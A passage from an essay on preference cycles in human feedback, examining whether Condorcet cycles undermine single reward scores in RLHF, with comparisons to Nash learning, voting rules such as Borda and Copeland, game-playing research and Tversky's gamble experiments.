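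Liu and colleagues randomly sampled ways of dividing a population among the six possible rankings of three responses, and found that about 6 percent produce a cycle. *The impartial culture maximizes the probability of majority cycles* (Tsetlin, Regenwetter and Grofman, 2003) cites an exact value of one sixteenth for large populations. These figures describe all conceivable populations, and cycles may be rarer in real ones. But a hundred responses contain 161,700 triples, so even a much lower rate per triple could leave a cycle somewhere.

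### When one response is still best

A cycle somewhere may not matter much, as the earlier case of four responses showed. Here is Liu and colleagues' full table for that case, in which each entry is the share who prefer the row to the column:

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 51% | 46% | 47% |
| B | 49% | 50% | 51% | 48% |
| C | 54% | 49% | 50% | 49% |
| D | 53% | 52% | 51% | 50% |

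A, B and C form the cycle, and D is the Condorcet winner. How the other three rank does not affect a model that always gives D.

The theorem behind this is that, without ties, an equilibrium can consist of a single response if and only if that response is a Condorcet winner, meaning it beats every other response. No opponent can win more than half the time against a Condorcet winner, and any policy that sometimes gives a different response loses to it. If a response isn't a Condorcet winner, some other response beats it, and an opponent can win more than half the time by always giving that one.

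A population with no Condorcet winner must have a cycle, but the table shows that a population with a cycle can still have a winner. The equilibrium has to mix responses only when there is no winner. Munos and colleagues consider this mixing an advantage because it gives some probability to what different groups prefer.

Liu and colleagues also show that cycles among lower-ranked responses don't affect the equilibrium. If no two responses tie, the responses split into layers, with everything in a higher layer beating everything in a lower one. Each layer is either one response or a set that a single cycle runs through. The equilibrium gives probability only to responses in the top layer. If that layer has three responses, all of them get some, but if it has four or more, some may get none. In one of their examples, A beats B, B beats C and D, C beats A and D, and D beats A, each by two to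 one. All four lie on one cycle, but the only equilibrium gives A, B and C a third each and never gives D, so someone whose favourite is D would not benefit from the mixing.

Liu and colleagues give their own version of the lopsided example, in which the fitted scores fail to rank the Condorcet winner first even though there is no cycle. Two labelers rank A over B over C, and three rank C over A over B. C is the Condorcet winner because it beats both A and B by three to two, but A gets the highest fitted score because all five labelers rank it above B.

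### Why cycles become nearly certain

Liu and colleagues assume that each labeler ranks the responses completely at random, which voting theorists call impartial culture. With three labelers, a given triple of responses then forms a cycle one time in eighteen. If n responses are divided into separate triples, the labelers' rankings of one triple are independent of their rankings of the others, so the chance that none of the triples cycles is (17/18) raised to the power n/3. With 120 responses that is about 10 percent. The chance of a cycle somewhere is therefore at least about 90 percent, and it approaches 100 percent exponentially fast as n grows.

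They say the random-ranking assumption is often unrealistic, so they extend the result to a more flexible model they call the Luce model. Each response has a positive weight. A labeler ranks the responses by picking a first choice at random, with chances proportional to the weights, then picking each next choice the same way from the responses that remain. With a fixed limit on how unequal the weights can be, a cycle still becomes nearly certain as the number of responses grows.

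Condorcet winners become rare under the same conditions. With m labelers and n responses, the chance that one exists shrinks in proportion to n^(1 − m/⌈m/2⌉), ignoring logarithmic factors, where ⌈m/2⌉ is half of m rounded up. For three labelers this is 1/√n, so a hundred times as many responses make a winner roughly a tenth as likely. *On the probability of a Condorcet winner among a large number of alternatives* (Sauermann, 2022) had proved this rate for an odd number of labelers with completely random rankings. Liu and colleagues show that unequal weights don't change it. The result holds even if a minority of the labelers have arbitrary rankings, or if one response is a clear favourite.

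They conclude that reward scores will almost always fail to represent human preferences, and that Nash learning will almost always produce a model that mixes different responses. They recommend that companies explore methods that don't use a reward score.

### Whose preferences cycle?

The theorem keeps the number of labelers fixed while the number of responses goes to infinity. *On likelihood of a Condorcet winner for uniformly random and independent voter preferences* (2025) calls this the "diametrically opposite" case to letting the number of voters grow. Liu and colleagues defend this setup on practical grounds, since a developer has a limited number of labelers, while a language model can generate unlimited responses. That is true, but the labelers are a sample that developers use to learn what a much larger population wants. A sample's majorities can differ from the population's, and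 Regenwetter, Adams and Grofman centre their analysis on this distinction in *On the (Sample) Condorcet Efficiency of Majority Rule*.

What does the whole population prefer under the Luce model? The answer takes four steps, and the first is a fact that Liu and colleagues use in their own proof:

1. Give each response a clock that rings once, at a random time drawn from an exponential distribution whose rate is the response's weight λ. Ranking the responses in the order their clocks ring gives every ranking exactly its Luce probability.
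2. Whether A comes before B depends only on the clocks of A and B.
3. For two such clocks, A's rings first with probability λ(A) / (λ(A) + λ(B)).
4. Set r = ln λ. The probability becomes exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))), which is the Bradley–Terry formula.

*Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (2026) proves the same result for the Plackett–Luce model, which extends Bradley–Terry to full rankings. In a footnote, Liu and colleagues warn against confusing their model with Plackett–Luce. But both use the same procedure, choosing one item at a time in proportion to its weight, as the description in the survey *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026) shows.

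This badly weakens the argument. In a population that follows the model behind the impossibility theorem, a reward score reproduces every percentage exactly, and there are no cycles. Another theorem in the same paper covers this situation, showing that if Bradley–Terry holds and there are no ties, the highest-scoring response is a Condorcet winner, and a model fully trained with either RLHF or Nash learning gives that response.

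The cycles come from the small panels. Suppose a favourite has weight 3 and each of its rivals has weight 2, so that 60 percent of the population prefers the favourite to any given rival. A panel of three gets this comparison right if at least two of its members prefer the favourite, which happens 65 percent of the time. Larger panels do better:

| Labelers | Chance of getting a 60/40 pair right | Expected upsets against 1,000 rivals |
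|---|---|---|
| 3 | 65% | 352 |
| 11 | 75% | 247 |
| 101 | 98% | about 20 |
| 501 | over 99.99% | fewer than 0.01 |

The last column shows why Condorcet winners disappear in the theorem. For any fixed panel of labelers, enough rival responses make it nearly certain that at least one will beat even a strong favourite by luck. But doubling the panel from 501 to about 1,000 would make such an upset very unlikely even among a million rivals. Liu and colleagues leave open what happens when the numbers of labelers and responses both grow. For a favourite with a clear margin, the number of labelers only has to grow with the logarithm of the number of responses to keep upsets unlikely.

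Their simulations cover only cases where luck matters, with panels of three to six labelers, 100 to 400 responses, and a favourite that beat each rival by at most about 62 to 38. The results matched the predicted rate, as they should, but they provide little evidence about large panels.

The theorem's guarantee gets weaker as the panel grows. If the largest weight is one and a half times the smallest, the lower bound guarantees an even chance of a cycle at about 5,000 responses for a panel of three, but only at about 10¹¹⁴ responses for a panel of 101. Cycles could appear with far fewer responses, but the theorem gives no useful guarantee for a panel that large.

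When the weights are equal, the population ties on every pair, so there is no true order for a larger panel to find, and cycles persist however large the panel gets. These cycles do no harm, because every policy wins exactly half its contests across the population. Nearly equal weights are similar. Accidental cycles last longest among responses that people like about equally, where a model loses least by choosing the wrong one.

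Accidental cycles are therefore a poor reason to give up reward scores. Fitting scores smooths them away, which a developer should want because these cycles are noise.

### Cycles that more labelers make clearer

None of this affects populations like the car panel, where the cycle is in the population itself. Here is the chance that a random panel shows a cycle among three responses in three kinds of population:

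| Population | Panel of 3 | Panel of 101 |
|---|---|---|
| Three equal groups, as in the car example | 22% | over 99% |
| Luce model with weights 9, 6 and 4 | 4% | under 0.1% |
| All six rankings equally common | 6% | 9% |

A panel of three can't distinguish these populations very well, but a panel of 101 can. Someone who finds a cycle in a small data set could learn a lot by asking more people about the same three responses.

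Tsetlin and colleagues prove that, with three options, the probability of a cycle falls to zero as the sample grows, unless the population itself has a cycle or ties on every pair. Among populations without a cycle, completely random rankings give the highest probability in the limit, 8.8 percent. The researchers conjecture that random rankings also give the highest probability when there are more than three options.

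List (2001), in *Some Remarks on the Probability of Cycles*, reaches a similar conclusion by starting with equally likely rankings and changing the probabilities slightly. As voters are added, the chance of a cycle approaches either zero or one, depending on the change. It approaches one only if the change moves the population towards Condorcet's pattern. List thinks this outcome is less typical, partly because several conditions must hold at once and partly because cycles seem rare in real votes.

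A larger panel won't always settle whether a population's preferences form a cycle. Tsetlin and colleagues describe a population in which slightly more than half the people rank A over B over C, and the rest divide evenly between B over C over A and C over A over B. About three quarters prefer A to B, and about three quarters prefer B to C, but only a bare majority prefers A to C. For any panel size, that majority can be so slim that almost half the time the panel wrongly favors C over A and shows a cycle that the population doesn't have. This error matters little, because even if C did narrowly beat A, a model that always gave A would lose to C only narrowly.

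The small-panel theorem applies directly when the panel is the whole population, as when a model has to serve only a committee of five. Any cycles in the committee's preferences are then real, however they arose. A developer training a model for the public has to serve a much larger population.

The case now rests only on the equivalence theorem and on populations that really are divided in Condorcet's way, where more data only makes the cycle clearer. The theorem doesn't account for the size of the majorities, so it doesn't show how much worse a model trained on a score would be. Liu and colleagues list the size of that error as an open problem. They also acknowledge that their results often assume full training on many responses, whereas in practice labelers compare only a few and developers stop training early.

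## The case that a single reward score is good enough

One score per response can't represent a cycle. The case for keeping the score is that developers need a sensible compromise among people who disagree, and training on scores usually finds one even when preferences cycle. Bad labels also seem to have caused many of the errors in reward models, and developers can clean up the labels without a new formula.

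### What the scores mean when the formula is wrong

Training with the Bradley–Terry formula still produces a ranking when the formula doesn't fit, and the ranking has a simple meaning. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) that it matches the Borda count, or ranking by average win rate. If judges compare every pair equally often, the proof is short:

1. If A's score rises slightly, the loss on the pair A and B changes at a rate equal to the predicted share for A minus the actual share.
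2. At the best fit, these differences cancel out across all of A's opponents, because otherwise a change in A's score would reduce the loss. A's average predicted win rate therefore equals its average actual win rate.
3. A response with a higher score has a higher predicted win rate against any given opponent. The scores therefore put the responses in order of their average actual win rates.

None of these steps assumes that preferences are free of cycles. They also lead to a useful guarantee. Suppose a developer draws the responses for comparison from the starting model, as is usual. Two responses drawn from the same model each win half the time on average, and RLHF shifts probability towards the responses with higher win rates. If the scores fit well, the trained policy therefore wins at least half its contests with the starting model, however strongly preferences cycle. (A badly fitted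 reward model can still lead the policy astray.)

On the car panel, a policy that always gives A beats B two to one and loses to C two to one. Against a random choice among the three replies it breaks even, as does the equal mix. It does worse than the mix only against an opponent who knows to submit C.

Borda has a weakness whether or not preferences form cycles. *Distributional Preference Learning* shows that Borda in effect scores a response by the share of other responses a person likes less, rather than by how much the person values it, so strong feelings count for little more than mild ones. In one of its examples, a low-income minority of students care a great deal about hearing of Pell Grants, a form of US government aid, and training on comparisons gives their wishes too little weight. Nash learning uses the same comparisons, so it can't measure strength of feeling either.

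### Five people and three colours

Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025), in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, use a small example to show what Borda can cost. Five people rank three colours. Two of them rank red first, then green, then blue. The other three rank blue first, then red, then green. A first place earns two points and a second place earns one:

| | Points from the two | Points from the three | Total | Average win rate |
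|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 4 | 3 | 7 | 70% |
| Blue | 0 | 6 | 6 | 60% |
| Green | 2 | 0 | 2 | 20% |

Three of the five people like blue best, but red gets the highest score. The best-fitting Bradley–Terry scores predict that 58 percent of people prefer red to blue, although only 40 percent do. With β at 0.1, a policy that initially gave the two colours equally often would end up giving red about 21 times as often as blue.

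There is no cycle here, since majorities prefer blue to red, red to green and blue to green. Red is still a defensible answer because it is everyone's first or second choice, while two people like blue least. If the five had to paint a shared office, red might well cause less trouble than blue.

Green's effect on the result is harder to defend. Without green, blue would have beaten red three to two and received the higher score. Adding green changes the winner even though nobody changes their view of red and blue. In RLHF, the equivalent of green is whatever weak responses the starting model happens to produce, and developers rarely consider voting theory when choosing them.

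When the colours form a cycle like the car panel's, Borda gives a tie. Maura-Rivero and colleagues point out that random variation in training will then give one option a slightly higher score, and the model will favour it for no good reason. The KL penalty limits this by keeping the model close to its starting mix of answers, but that mix may not be what people want. They would replace the score with maximal lotteries, the voting-theory name for the Nash equilibrium of the preference game.

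### One label per pair

RLHF does respect majorities in one common situation. Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) argue in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* that the method works so well in practice, despite failing many of voting theory's tests, because developers usually pay one person to label each pair. Every entry in the preference matrix is then 0 or 100 percent. A response that wins all its comparisons (the Condorcet winner) has an average win rate of 100 percent. Every other response has lost at least once, so the scores put the Condorcet winner first. If the labels contain no cycles, the second response has lost only to the first, the third only to the first two, and so on, so the scores reproduce the whole ranking.

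The assumption about labelling is realistic, but it means that one person's choice counts as the "majority" on each pair. Suppose a developer picks one of the five people at random to judge each pair of colours. Blue wins both of its comparisons 36 percent of the time. Red wins both of its comparisons 40 percent of the time, because nobody prefers green to red. The remaining 24 percent of the time, the labels form a cycle, even though the group's majority preferences don't. The theorem guarantees that training respects the labels, but the labels are slightly more likely to favour red than blue.

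A real reward model also learns from thousands of similar pairs together. Even with one label per pair, it learns how often people choose one kind of response over another. This is much like having many labelers for the same pair, so the scores are likely to move back towards Borda scores.

Xiao and colleagues themselves call the agreement with majority rule "largely incidental" and attribute it to the cost of labelling. They recommend that developers who can afford several labels per pair take a majority vote on each pair and train only on the result. The scores then follow the Copeland rule, which ranks each response by how many others it beats. Blue beats two colours, red beats one and green beats none, so blue gets the highest score. The same change would put A first in the lopsided example, where RLHF chose B.

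A developer who wants to follow majorities can do so with an ordinary reward model whenever the majorities are consistent. The drawback is that a 51 percent majority then counts as much as a 99 percent one. On the car panel, each reply beats one other, so the Copeland rule gives a tie, as Borda does.

### Scores that depend on features

The argument so far assumes that training can give each response whatever score fits best. A real reward model computes the score from features of the response, so changing one response's score also changes others. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, study the simplest case, in which each response is a list of numbers and its score is a weighted sum of them. They prove that training with the Bradley–Terry loss, or many similar losses, can then score one response above another even when most people, or all of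 them, prefer the other.

The counterexample starts with three responses with two features each: a = (2, 1), b = (1, 1) and c = (0, 0). A majority, say two thirds, values both features equally and ranks the responses a, b, c. Everyone else dislikes the first feature, ignores the second and ranks them c, b, a. The best fit spaces the three scores evenly. Since a and b differ only in the first feature, even spacing requires putting all the weight on that feature and none on the second.

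The example also includes a near-copy of each response, such as c′ = (−0.01, 0.02) for c. The majority prefers c′ to c because its features add up to more, and the minority prefers it because it has less of the first feature. But the fitted score depends almost entirely on the first feature, so c scores higher than c′. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that the example violates majority rule too, although a score that agreed with every majority was available. Weighting both features equally would have produced such a score.

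This example has no cycles, so it is a criticism of how developers fit the score, not a reason to train a population of models. The damage is also small, because the two responses are nearly identical and their scores differ by only about 0.005. RLHF with β at 0.1 would therefore raise the odds of c against c′ by only about 5 percent. The theorem shows that such errors can happen, but it doesn't show that they are often large.

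Ge and colleagues show that training on majority votes fixes the majority problem for weighted sums. But they also prove that any rule of this kind that uses only majorities will sometimes overrule a unanimous preference, which is a problem for the Copeland repair. They propose a more complicated rule, leximax Copeland, which follows both majorities and unanimous preferences and still outputs a ranking that one weighted sum can produce.

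*Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) treats principles such as helpfulness and harmlessness as the voters. This makes unanimity a more practical concern than it is among hundreds of people, who rarely all agree. A response that is both less helpful and more toxic than another surely shouldn't get a higher score.

A more flexible reward score can still fail. Counterexamples exist for polynomial scores of any fixed degree and for small neural networks of any fixed width. The polynomial counterexamples get larger as the degree rises, with degree d requiring d(d + 1) + 2 responses, or 112 for degree 10.

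Better data helps, at least in theory. In the earlier example, c and c′ were so close that their comparison hardly affected the fit. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that weighted-sum scores agree with every unanimous preference if the comparisons cover all directions in the feature space evenly and every pair is the same distance apart. With such data, a voter's loss depends only on the length of the list of weights and its angle to the voter's own weights. If the score contradicted a unanimous preference, the trainer could tilt the weights towards that preference without changing their length. This would reduce their angle to every voter's weights, and so every voter's loss, which means the original weights can't have been the best fit.

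Rescaling the distances is easy, but covering every direction evenly is much harder when a language model has thousands of features. Hollender and Kraiczy call the setting idealized.

Even perfectly balanced data doesn't make the scores follow majorities, and Hollender and Kraiczy doubt that they should. If votes split 51 to 49 percent, majority rule requires the score to follow the larger group completely, and a small shift in opinion would reverse the result. They think a blend of the two groups' preferences would often be better. They also mention a reweighted Bradley–Terry loss by Procaccia and colleagues (2025) for a problem related to the green one, in which near-copies of a response affect the result.

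In *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF*, Dai and Fleisig (2024) question whether the tests used for elections suit reward models. An election has a fixed list of candidates, and voting theory usually assumes that every voter ranks them all. In RLHF, each labeler sees a tiny sample of responses, and the score has to work for responses nobody has compared. They propose a version of the Condorcet test based on the average strength of people's preferences. A single score can always pass this test, because each response's average value to people is itself a score. But comparisons record only which response people chose, not how strongly they preferred it, so training on them gives a result closer to a Borda count.

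### The price of one score

*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) splits the gap between a reward model's loss and the lowest possible loss into two parts. These are the "embedding loss", which comes from features too coarse to tell responses apart, and the "agreement cost", which comes from preferences that no set of scores can fit, such as cycles.

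Dong and colleagues illustrate this with three responses that form the same two-to-one cycle as the car panel. Each response is described by two yes-or-no features. A reward model given only the first feature can't distinguish two of the responses. A model given both features can distinguish all three, but then it has to fit a cycle. They conclude that richer features reduce the loss from responses the model can't distinguish and increase the loss from cycles.

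In this example, though, the total loss doesn't change. Either model's best prediction is an even split for every pair, so the loss has only moved from one part to the other. In general, a model with richer features can be fitted without using the extra detail, so with enough data its best fit should be at least as good. Dong and colleagues often got the lowest total loss with a moderate number of features, in tests that included joke ratings, sushi rankings and chatbot answers. Limited data or imperfect training may explain that better than cycles do.

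Their more useful result is a lower bound on the loss in agreement that grows with the square of the sum of the log-odds around each triple. That sum is 2.08 for the car panel, about five times the 0.41 for the earlier 60 percent example, so the panel's loss in agreement works out about 25 times as large. Weak cycles therefore reduce accuracy very little. However, this is accuracy at predicting judges' choices, and a small error can still change which of two close responses ranks first.

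### Better labels with the same formula

The best practical evidence for keeping the formula comes from the company Skywork AI. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) gathered 40 million public comparisons and cleaned them. Human annotators first checked a small set under strict rules, using search engines for facts and running code where they could. Language models then labelled more pairs, using the human-checked ones as examples, and reward models helped filter the rest. About 26 million pairs remained. The team trained eight reward models on these pairs using only the Bradley–Terry loss, and also tried adding discarded pairs with the labels swapped.

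Here is how the 8-billion-parameter version compares with earlier models. The last column gives accuracy on 16,000 comparisons by real users of a chatbot-comparison site:

| | Average over seven benchmarks | Real users' choices |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier Skywork model of the same size | 69.1 | 62.2 |
| Best earlier open model, with 70 billion parameters | 73.8 | 64.2 |
| New model, cleaned data | 85.8 | 77.3 |
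| New model, cleaned data plus swapped labels | 88.6 | 79.8 |

The earlier Skywork model in the first row also started from the same family of language models. If cycles had been the main reason it predicted users' choices badly, a new model with the same formula could hardly have gained 18 points. More data alone wasn't enough, because adding 12 million uncleaned pairs to an early version brought no improvement.

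Liu, Zeng and colleagues also compared reward models built on one 27-billion-parameter language model and found that none of the versions trained with altered loss functions beat the original on average. This is weaker evidence because they cite a preference model that can represent cycles as one of the alternatives but don't include it in their table of results, and because they limit the claim to that one series of models.

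The cleaning method treats a disputed label as a mistake to find and correct. That is reasonable for a wrong date or a broken program. But if two groups want different things, it can keep one group's labels and discard or reverse the other's, which would remove a real cycle along with the errors. Liu, Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't thoroughly check the swapped pairs, and that their annotators followed set guidelines, which may miss minority preferences. They also cite research in which more data improved learning of objective preferences but not subjective ones. The benchmarks can't settle the matter because they generally mark one response in each pair as right.

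### Tasks with checkable answers

Cycles don't arise when a response's quality is a fact about that response alone. For example, a proof is either valid or invalid, and a program passes some number of tests. If A passes more tests than B and B passes more than C, then A passes more than C. The number of tests passed is already a score, so developers can use it as the reward without asking anyone to compare responses. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 8* describes developers turning to preferences when there is no right answer, such as when they ask which of two poems is better.

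A checkable task can still produce cycles if developers care about several qualities and prefer whichever response wins on most of them. Suppose three correct programs rank A, B, C for speed, B, C, A for memory use and C, A, B for readability. A then beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each on two of the three qualities, which is the same cycle as the car panel's. A developer can avoid the cycle by scoring each program on each quality and adding up the scores, but someone has to decide how much speed to give up for readability.

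## Whether the cycles found in games should be expected among responses

Comparing two responses has the form of a game, so researchers have borrowed ideas from game-playing AI. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) treats language models as players whose matches an AI judge decides, and cites the spinning-top paper as a reason to test each model against many opponents. But responses differ from strategies in a game in ways that affect how many cycles to expect and how much harm those cycles would do.

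### Responses can't react to each other

The proof that Go contains a cycle of at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strategies depends on players reacting to each other's moves. Two models answering the same prompt can't do this, however long their responses are, because neither sees the other's response before finishing its own. Czarnecki and colleagues assign zero bits to every game that ends after one step, so for these games their theorem covers only a single strategy, which can't form a cycle.

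Rock-paper-scissors also has zero bits, and its cycle comes from the rules. In the preference game the judges take the place of the rules, so any cycle among responses must come from them. It may come from a crowd whose members disagree, as in the car panel, or from one AI judge whose choices mix several rankings, as *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* proposes. Any pattern of wins and losses is mathematically possible, because a judge sees both responses and could prefer either one in every pair. How often cycles occur depends on how real people and AI judges choose, which the enormous cycles in Go don't help us predict.

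The theorem's guarantee could apply again where models take turns. In a debate, each model reads the other's arguments before answering, and a judge picks the winner. Suppose each debater chooses ten times between two equally good phrasings while the result is still open, which sends ten bits. If a debater can also concede, the theorem applies, and there is a cycle of at least 1,024 debating strategies. Negotiations and long conversations between models leave room for far more such choices. These strategies would be as contrived as the Go players who resign on cue, so the theorem wouldn't show that training finds them. But a cycle could then come from the debaters as well as from the judge.

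Researchers already have language models compete in this kind of setting. *Agent Island* (2026) reports 999 multi-player games among 49 models and gives each model one skill score. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 came first with 5.64, well ahead of the runner-up's 3.10. This ranking can't show whether some models' strategies counter others', because single scores can't represent a cycle.

### Chess has an unbeatable strategy

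In another respect, preferences could be worse than board games. *On Zermelo's theorem* (2016) extends a famous result about chess to every finite two-player game in which the players take turns and nothing is hidden. Either the first player can force a win, or the second player can, or both have strategies that can't lose. The usual argument works backwards:

1. In a position with one move left, the player to move picks the result they like best, which settles what the position is worth.
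2. One move earlier, the player can treat each of those positions as a finished game with a known result, and again picks the best.
3. Repeating this back to the opening gives each side a best move in every position.

One side may still have an advantage, so Czarnecki and colleagues have each pair of strategies play twice, swapping sides. A player who knows the best moves for both sides can't lose such a pair of games. If White can force a win, the player wins as White and at worst loses as Black, which ties the pair. If neither side can force a win, the player at least draws both games. Chess therefore has an unbeatable strategy that never needs to randomize.

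Liu and colleagues prove that a preference game without ties has an unbeaten single response only if there is a Condorcet winner. Chess has at least one unbeatable strategy, even though it has more strategies than anyone could list. The car panel has only three replies, but each loses to another by two to one.

Schipper, Duersch and Oechssler prove a similar rule in *Pure Strategy Equilibria in Symmetric Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* for two-player games where both players have the same options and one player's gain is the other's loss. They also show that an unbeaten option exists when payoffs are quasiconcave. Roughly, this means that the options lie along a line and, against any given opponent, an option does worse the further it is from the best one.

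Some disagreements about responses fit that condition. Suppose replies differ only in length, and each person likes a reply less the further it is in either direction from their ideal length. The median person's ideal length then loses to no other, because at least half of the people prefer it to anything longer and at least half prefer it to anything shorter. People can disagree strongly about length without creating a cycle. But the replies in the car example differ in kind (a verdict, a page of costs and a question), and no way of ordering them along a line makes all three groups' rankings fit this pattern.

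The contrast with chess has limits. Nobody can work backwards through the whole game, so a developer can know that an unbeatable strategy exists without knowing how to train one. The theorem also doesn't cover StarCraft, because players act at the same time and can't see the whole map. AlphaStar's league, the best-known case for training a population, therefore comes from a game where the theorem doesn't guarantee an unbeatable strategy.

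### Cycles between models and cycles between responses

Much of the evidence about cycles comes from comparing whole models, and a cycle between models doesn't require a cycle between responses. Suppose three models answer three prompts, and every judge agrees on how the answers rank:

| | Best answer | Second | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | Model A | Model B | Model C |
| Prompt 2 | Model B | Model C | Model A |
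| Prompt 3 | Model C | Model A | Model B |

Model A beats Model B on two prompts out of three, B beats C on two out of three, and C beats A on two out of three. The models form a cycle, even though the responses to any single prompt do not. If a single Model D is trained to answer the first prompt as well as A, the second as well as B and the third as well as C, it ties with A on the first prompt and beats A on the other two. Counting a tie as half a win, D scores 83 percent against A. It scores the same against B and C.

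An ordinary reward model could guide this training because it scores each response given its prompt. The rankings follow the same pattern as those of the three groups in the car panel, with prompts in place of people. But a model receives the prompt before it answers, whereas it usually has no information about which group a user belongs to.

The same reasoning works for any number of prompts. If every prompt has a Condorcet winner, a model that always gives that response wins or ties on each prompt, and therefore overall.

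Dudík, Hofmann and colleagues (2015), in *Contextual Dueling Bandits*, study a general version of this problem, with search engines as one application. They treat each policy as a single option and look for a random mixture of policies that no policy in a permitted set can beat. If the set contains only A, B and C, the solution is to use each a third of the time. If it also contains D, the solution is D alone, which beats that mixture by 83 to 17. A developer who noticed the cycle and released all three models would have done much worse than one who kept training a single model. However, a real model may be too small to match the best answer on every prompt, and then a cycle between models can reflect a genuine trade-off.

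Models can form a cycle even on a single prompt where everyone ranks the responses the same way. Munos and colleagues give an example with nine responses, numbered from 1 (the worst) to 9 (the best). One model picks at random from 2, 4 and 9, another from 1, 6 and 8, and a third from 3, 5 and 7. The first beats the second, the second beats the third, and the third beats the first, each five times in nine. A model that always gives response 9 beats all three.

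Conversely, cycles on individual prompts can disappear when results are averaged. Xu and colleagues had GPT-4-Turbo compare answers from 20 models, and its preferences formed cycles on some prompts. When they averaged over all the prompts, they found no cycles between the models. They suggest that the consistent judgments outnumbered the cyclic ones and hid them. *Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback* (2026) reports that GPT-4 beat every other selected model in older votes from the comparison site Chatbot Arena. This is not very informative, because users' preferences could still have cycled on many individual prompts.

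Looking at each prompt separately avoids these problems but requires much more data. Ma, Feuerriegel and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning*, train a model to predict the equilibrium for any context, which can be a prompt, a task or a group of users, without solving a separate game for each one. In any one context, people have usually compared only a few of the models being evaluated, so the method has to estimate the rest of the preference matrix. Errors in these estimates can carry over to the equilibrium, and the researchers designed the method largely to limit this effect.

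### Where trained models would sit

If responses formed a spinning top, language models would probably start their preference training near the tip. A model that has learned from text and example answers already writes competent replies, much as AlphaStar played competently after imitating people. The KL penalty keeps it close to that starting point. By Czarnecki and colleagues' reasoning about strong starting agents, training one model against few or no opponents might be enough.

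In the toy game with an expert, the cycle of rock, paper and scissors was below the best strategy, but among responses the cycle could be at the top. If the car example had a fourth reply that got the cost of leasing so badly wrong that everyone ranked it last, Nash clustering would put the three good replies in the top cluster and the wrong one by itself at the bottom. Most people agree that a wrong answer is worse than a right one. Once a model has stopped making mistakes, the remaining differences are in things like length, tone and emphasis, where people have different tastes.

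Blotto, the game of dividing units among fields, has this kind of shape. As in response comparison, each player makes one choice without seeing the other's. A judge who prefers whichever response is better on most qualities creates a similar game if improving one quality worsens another, as when a fuller explanation makes a response longer. If a response could be the best on every quality, it would win every comparison and there would be no cycle at the top.

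*Beyond Arrow* (2026) shows how easily trade-offs of this kind produce cycles. It compares whole models in 57 academic subjects, using six measures that include accuracy, running time and length of output. For each set of three measures, it ranks one model above another if the model does better on at least two of them. At least one cycle appeared in 51 of the 57 subjects. The test was generous, because a subject counted if any three models formed a cycle under any three measures. The researchers also chose the rule for comparing models, and people might weigh accuracy much more heavily than running time.

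No study appears to have measured how much responses cycle at different levels of quality, by Nash clustering or any other method. The nearest evidence comes from Xu and colleagues, who sorted trios of models by how close they were in performance. With GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, a trio of models far apart in performance produced cycles on 4 percent of prompts, and a trio of similar models did so on 8.5 percent. Across all the trios, cycles were most common when the models were closest. This doesn't show how cycling changes with quality, because three equally weak models and three equally strong ones both count as close.

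Their other judge, the weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo, produced cycles on 21 to 23 percent of prompts in every kind of trio. Tossing a coin for each pair would produce a cycle 25 percent of the time. The researchers suspect that GPT-3.5-Turbo often couldn't tell which answer was better. If so, very good responses might appear to form many cycles only because the judge can't rank them, and a better judge would find fewer. Chess doesn't have this problem, since checkmate is equally clear at every level of play.

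Huang and colleagues train a model in a way that fits the upside-down shape better than the spinning top. In the first round, their method doubles the weight of the ranking part of preferences and ignores the cyclic part. By the third round, the cyclic part has about 40 percent of its normal weight. On one benchmark, this schedule raised the win rate by 1.75 percentage points over fixed weights, but on another, with a different preference model, fixed weights did slightly better in the second round. These results don't show where cycles occur among responses. Neither does the researchers' direct test of learning cycles, because they built its data so that three responses formed a cycle and a fourth beat them all.

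Existing methods could be adapted to measure the shape. *ELSPR* (2025) calculates the share of responses that belong to at least one cycle, but it pools responses from all questions and does not separate good responses from bad ones. *BlitzRank* (2026) puts responses that share a cycle in the same tier and ranks the tiers from best to worst. Counting the responses in each tier would show the rough shape for each prompt.

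However, a single upset can merge many tiers into one. Suppose ten responses have a perfect ranking except that the worst beats the best. A cycle then runs through all ten, so they form one tier. If all the majorities are the same size, Nash clustering puts only the best, second-best and worst responses in the top cluster and each of the other seven in its own cluster. But Nash clustering can group responses that don't form a cycle, such as two that tie with each other and beat everything else. In 3 × 3 Go, Czarnecki and colleagues found clusters of several strategies even at the highest level, which they attributed to the game's symmetries.

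## How often human preferences over responses cycle

Researchers have to study people to learn how often their preferences over responses cycle, because results from games don't show this. People's votes on language models show a small cyclic component, which can occur without any majority cycle. The two main studies of those votes don't identify a majority cycle, and there is very little data on people comparing several responses to the same prompt.

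### Tversky's gambles

The best-known evidence that one person's preferences can cycle comes from an experiment that the psychologist Amos Tversky published in 1969. He had students choose between pairs of gambles from a set of five, whose details Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober (2025) list in *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom*:

| Gamble | a | b | c | d | e |
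|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of winning | 7/24 | 8/24 | 9/24 | 10/24 | 11/24 |
| Prize | $5.00 | $4.75 | $4.50 | $4.25 | $4.00 |

The students saw each chance of winning as part of a wheel, so neighbouring gambles looked about equally likely to win. Tversky expected some students to ignore the small difference in odds and take the larger prize, choosing a over b, b over c, c over d and d over e. But the difference in odds between a and e is easy to see, so he expected the same students to choose e over a, which would complete a cycle of five gambles.

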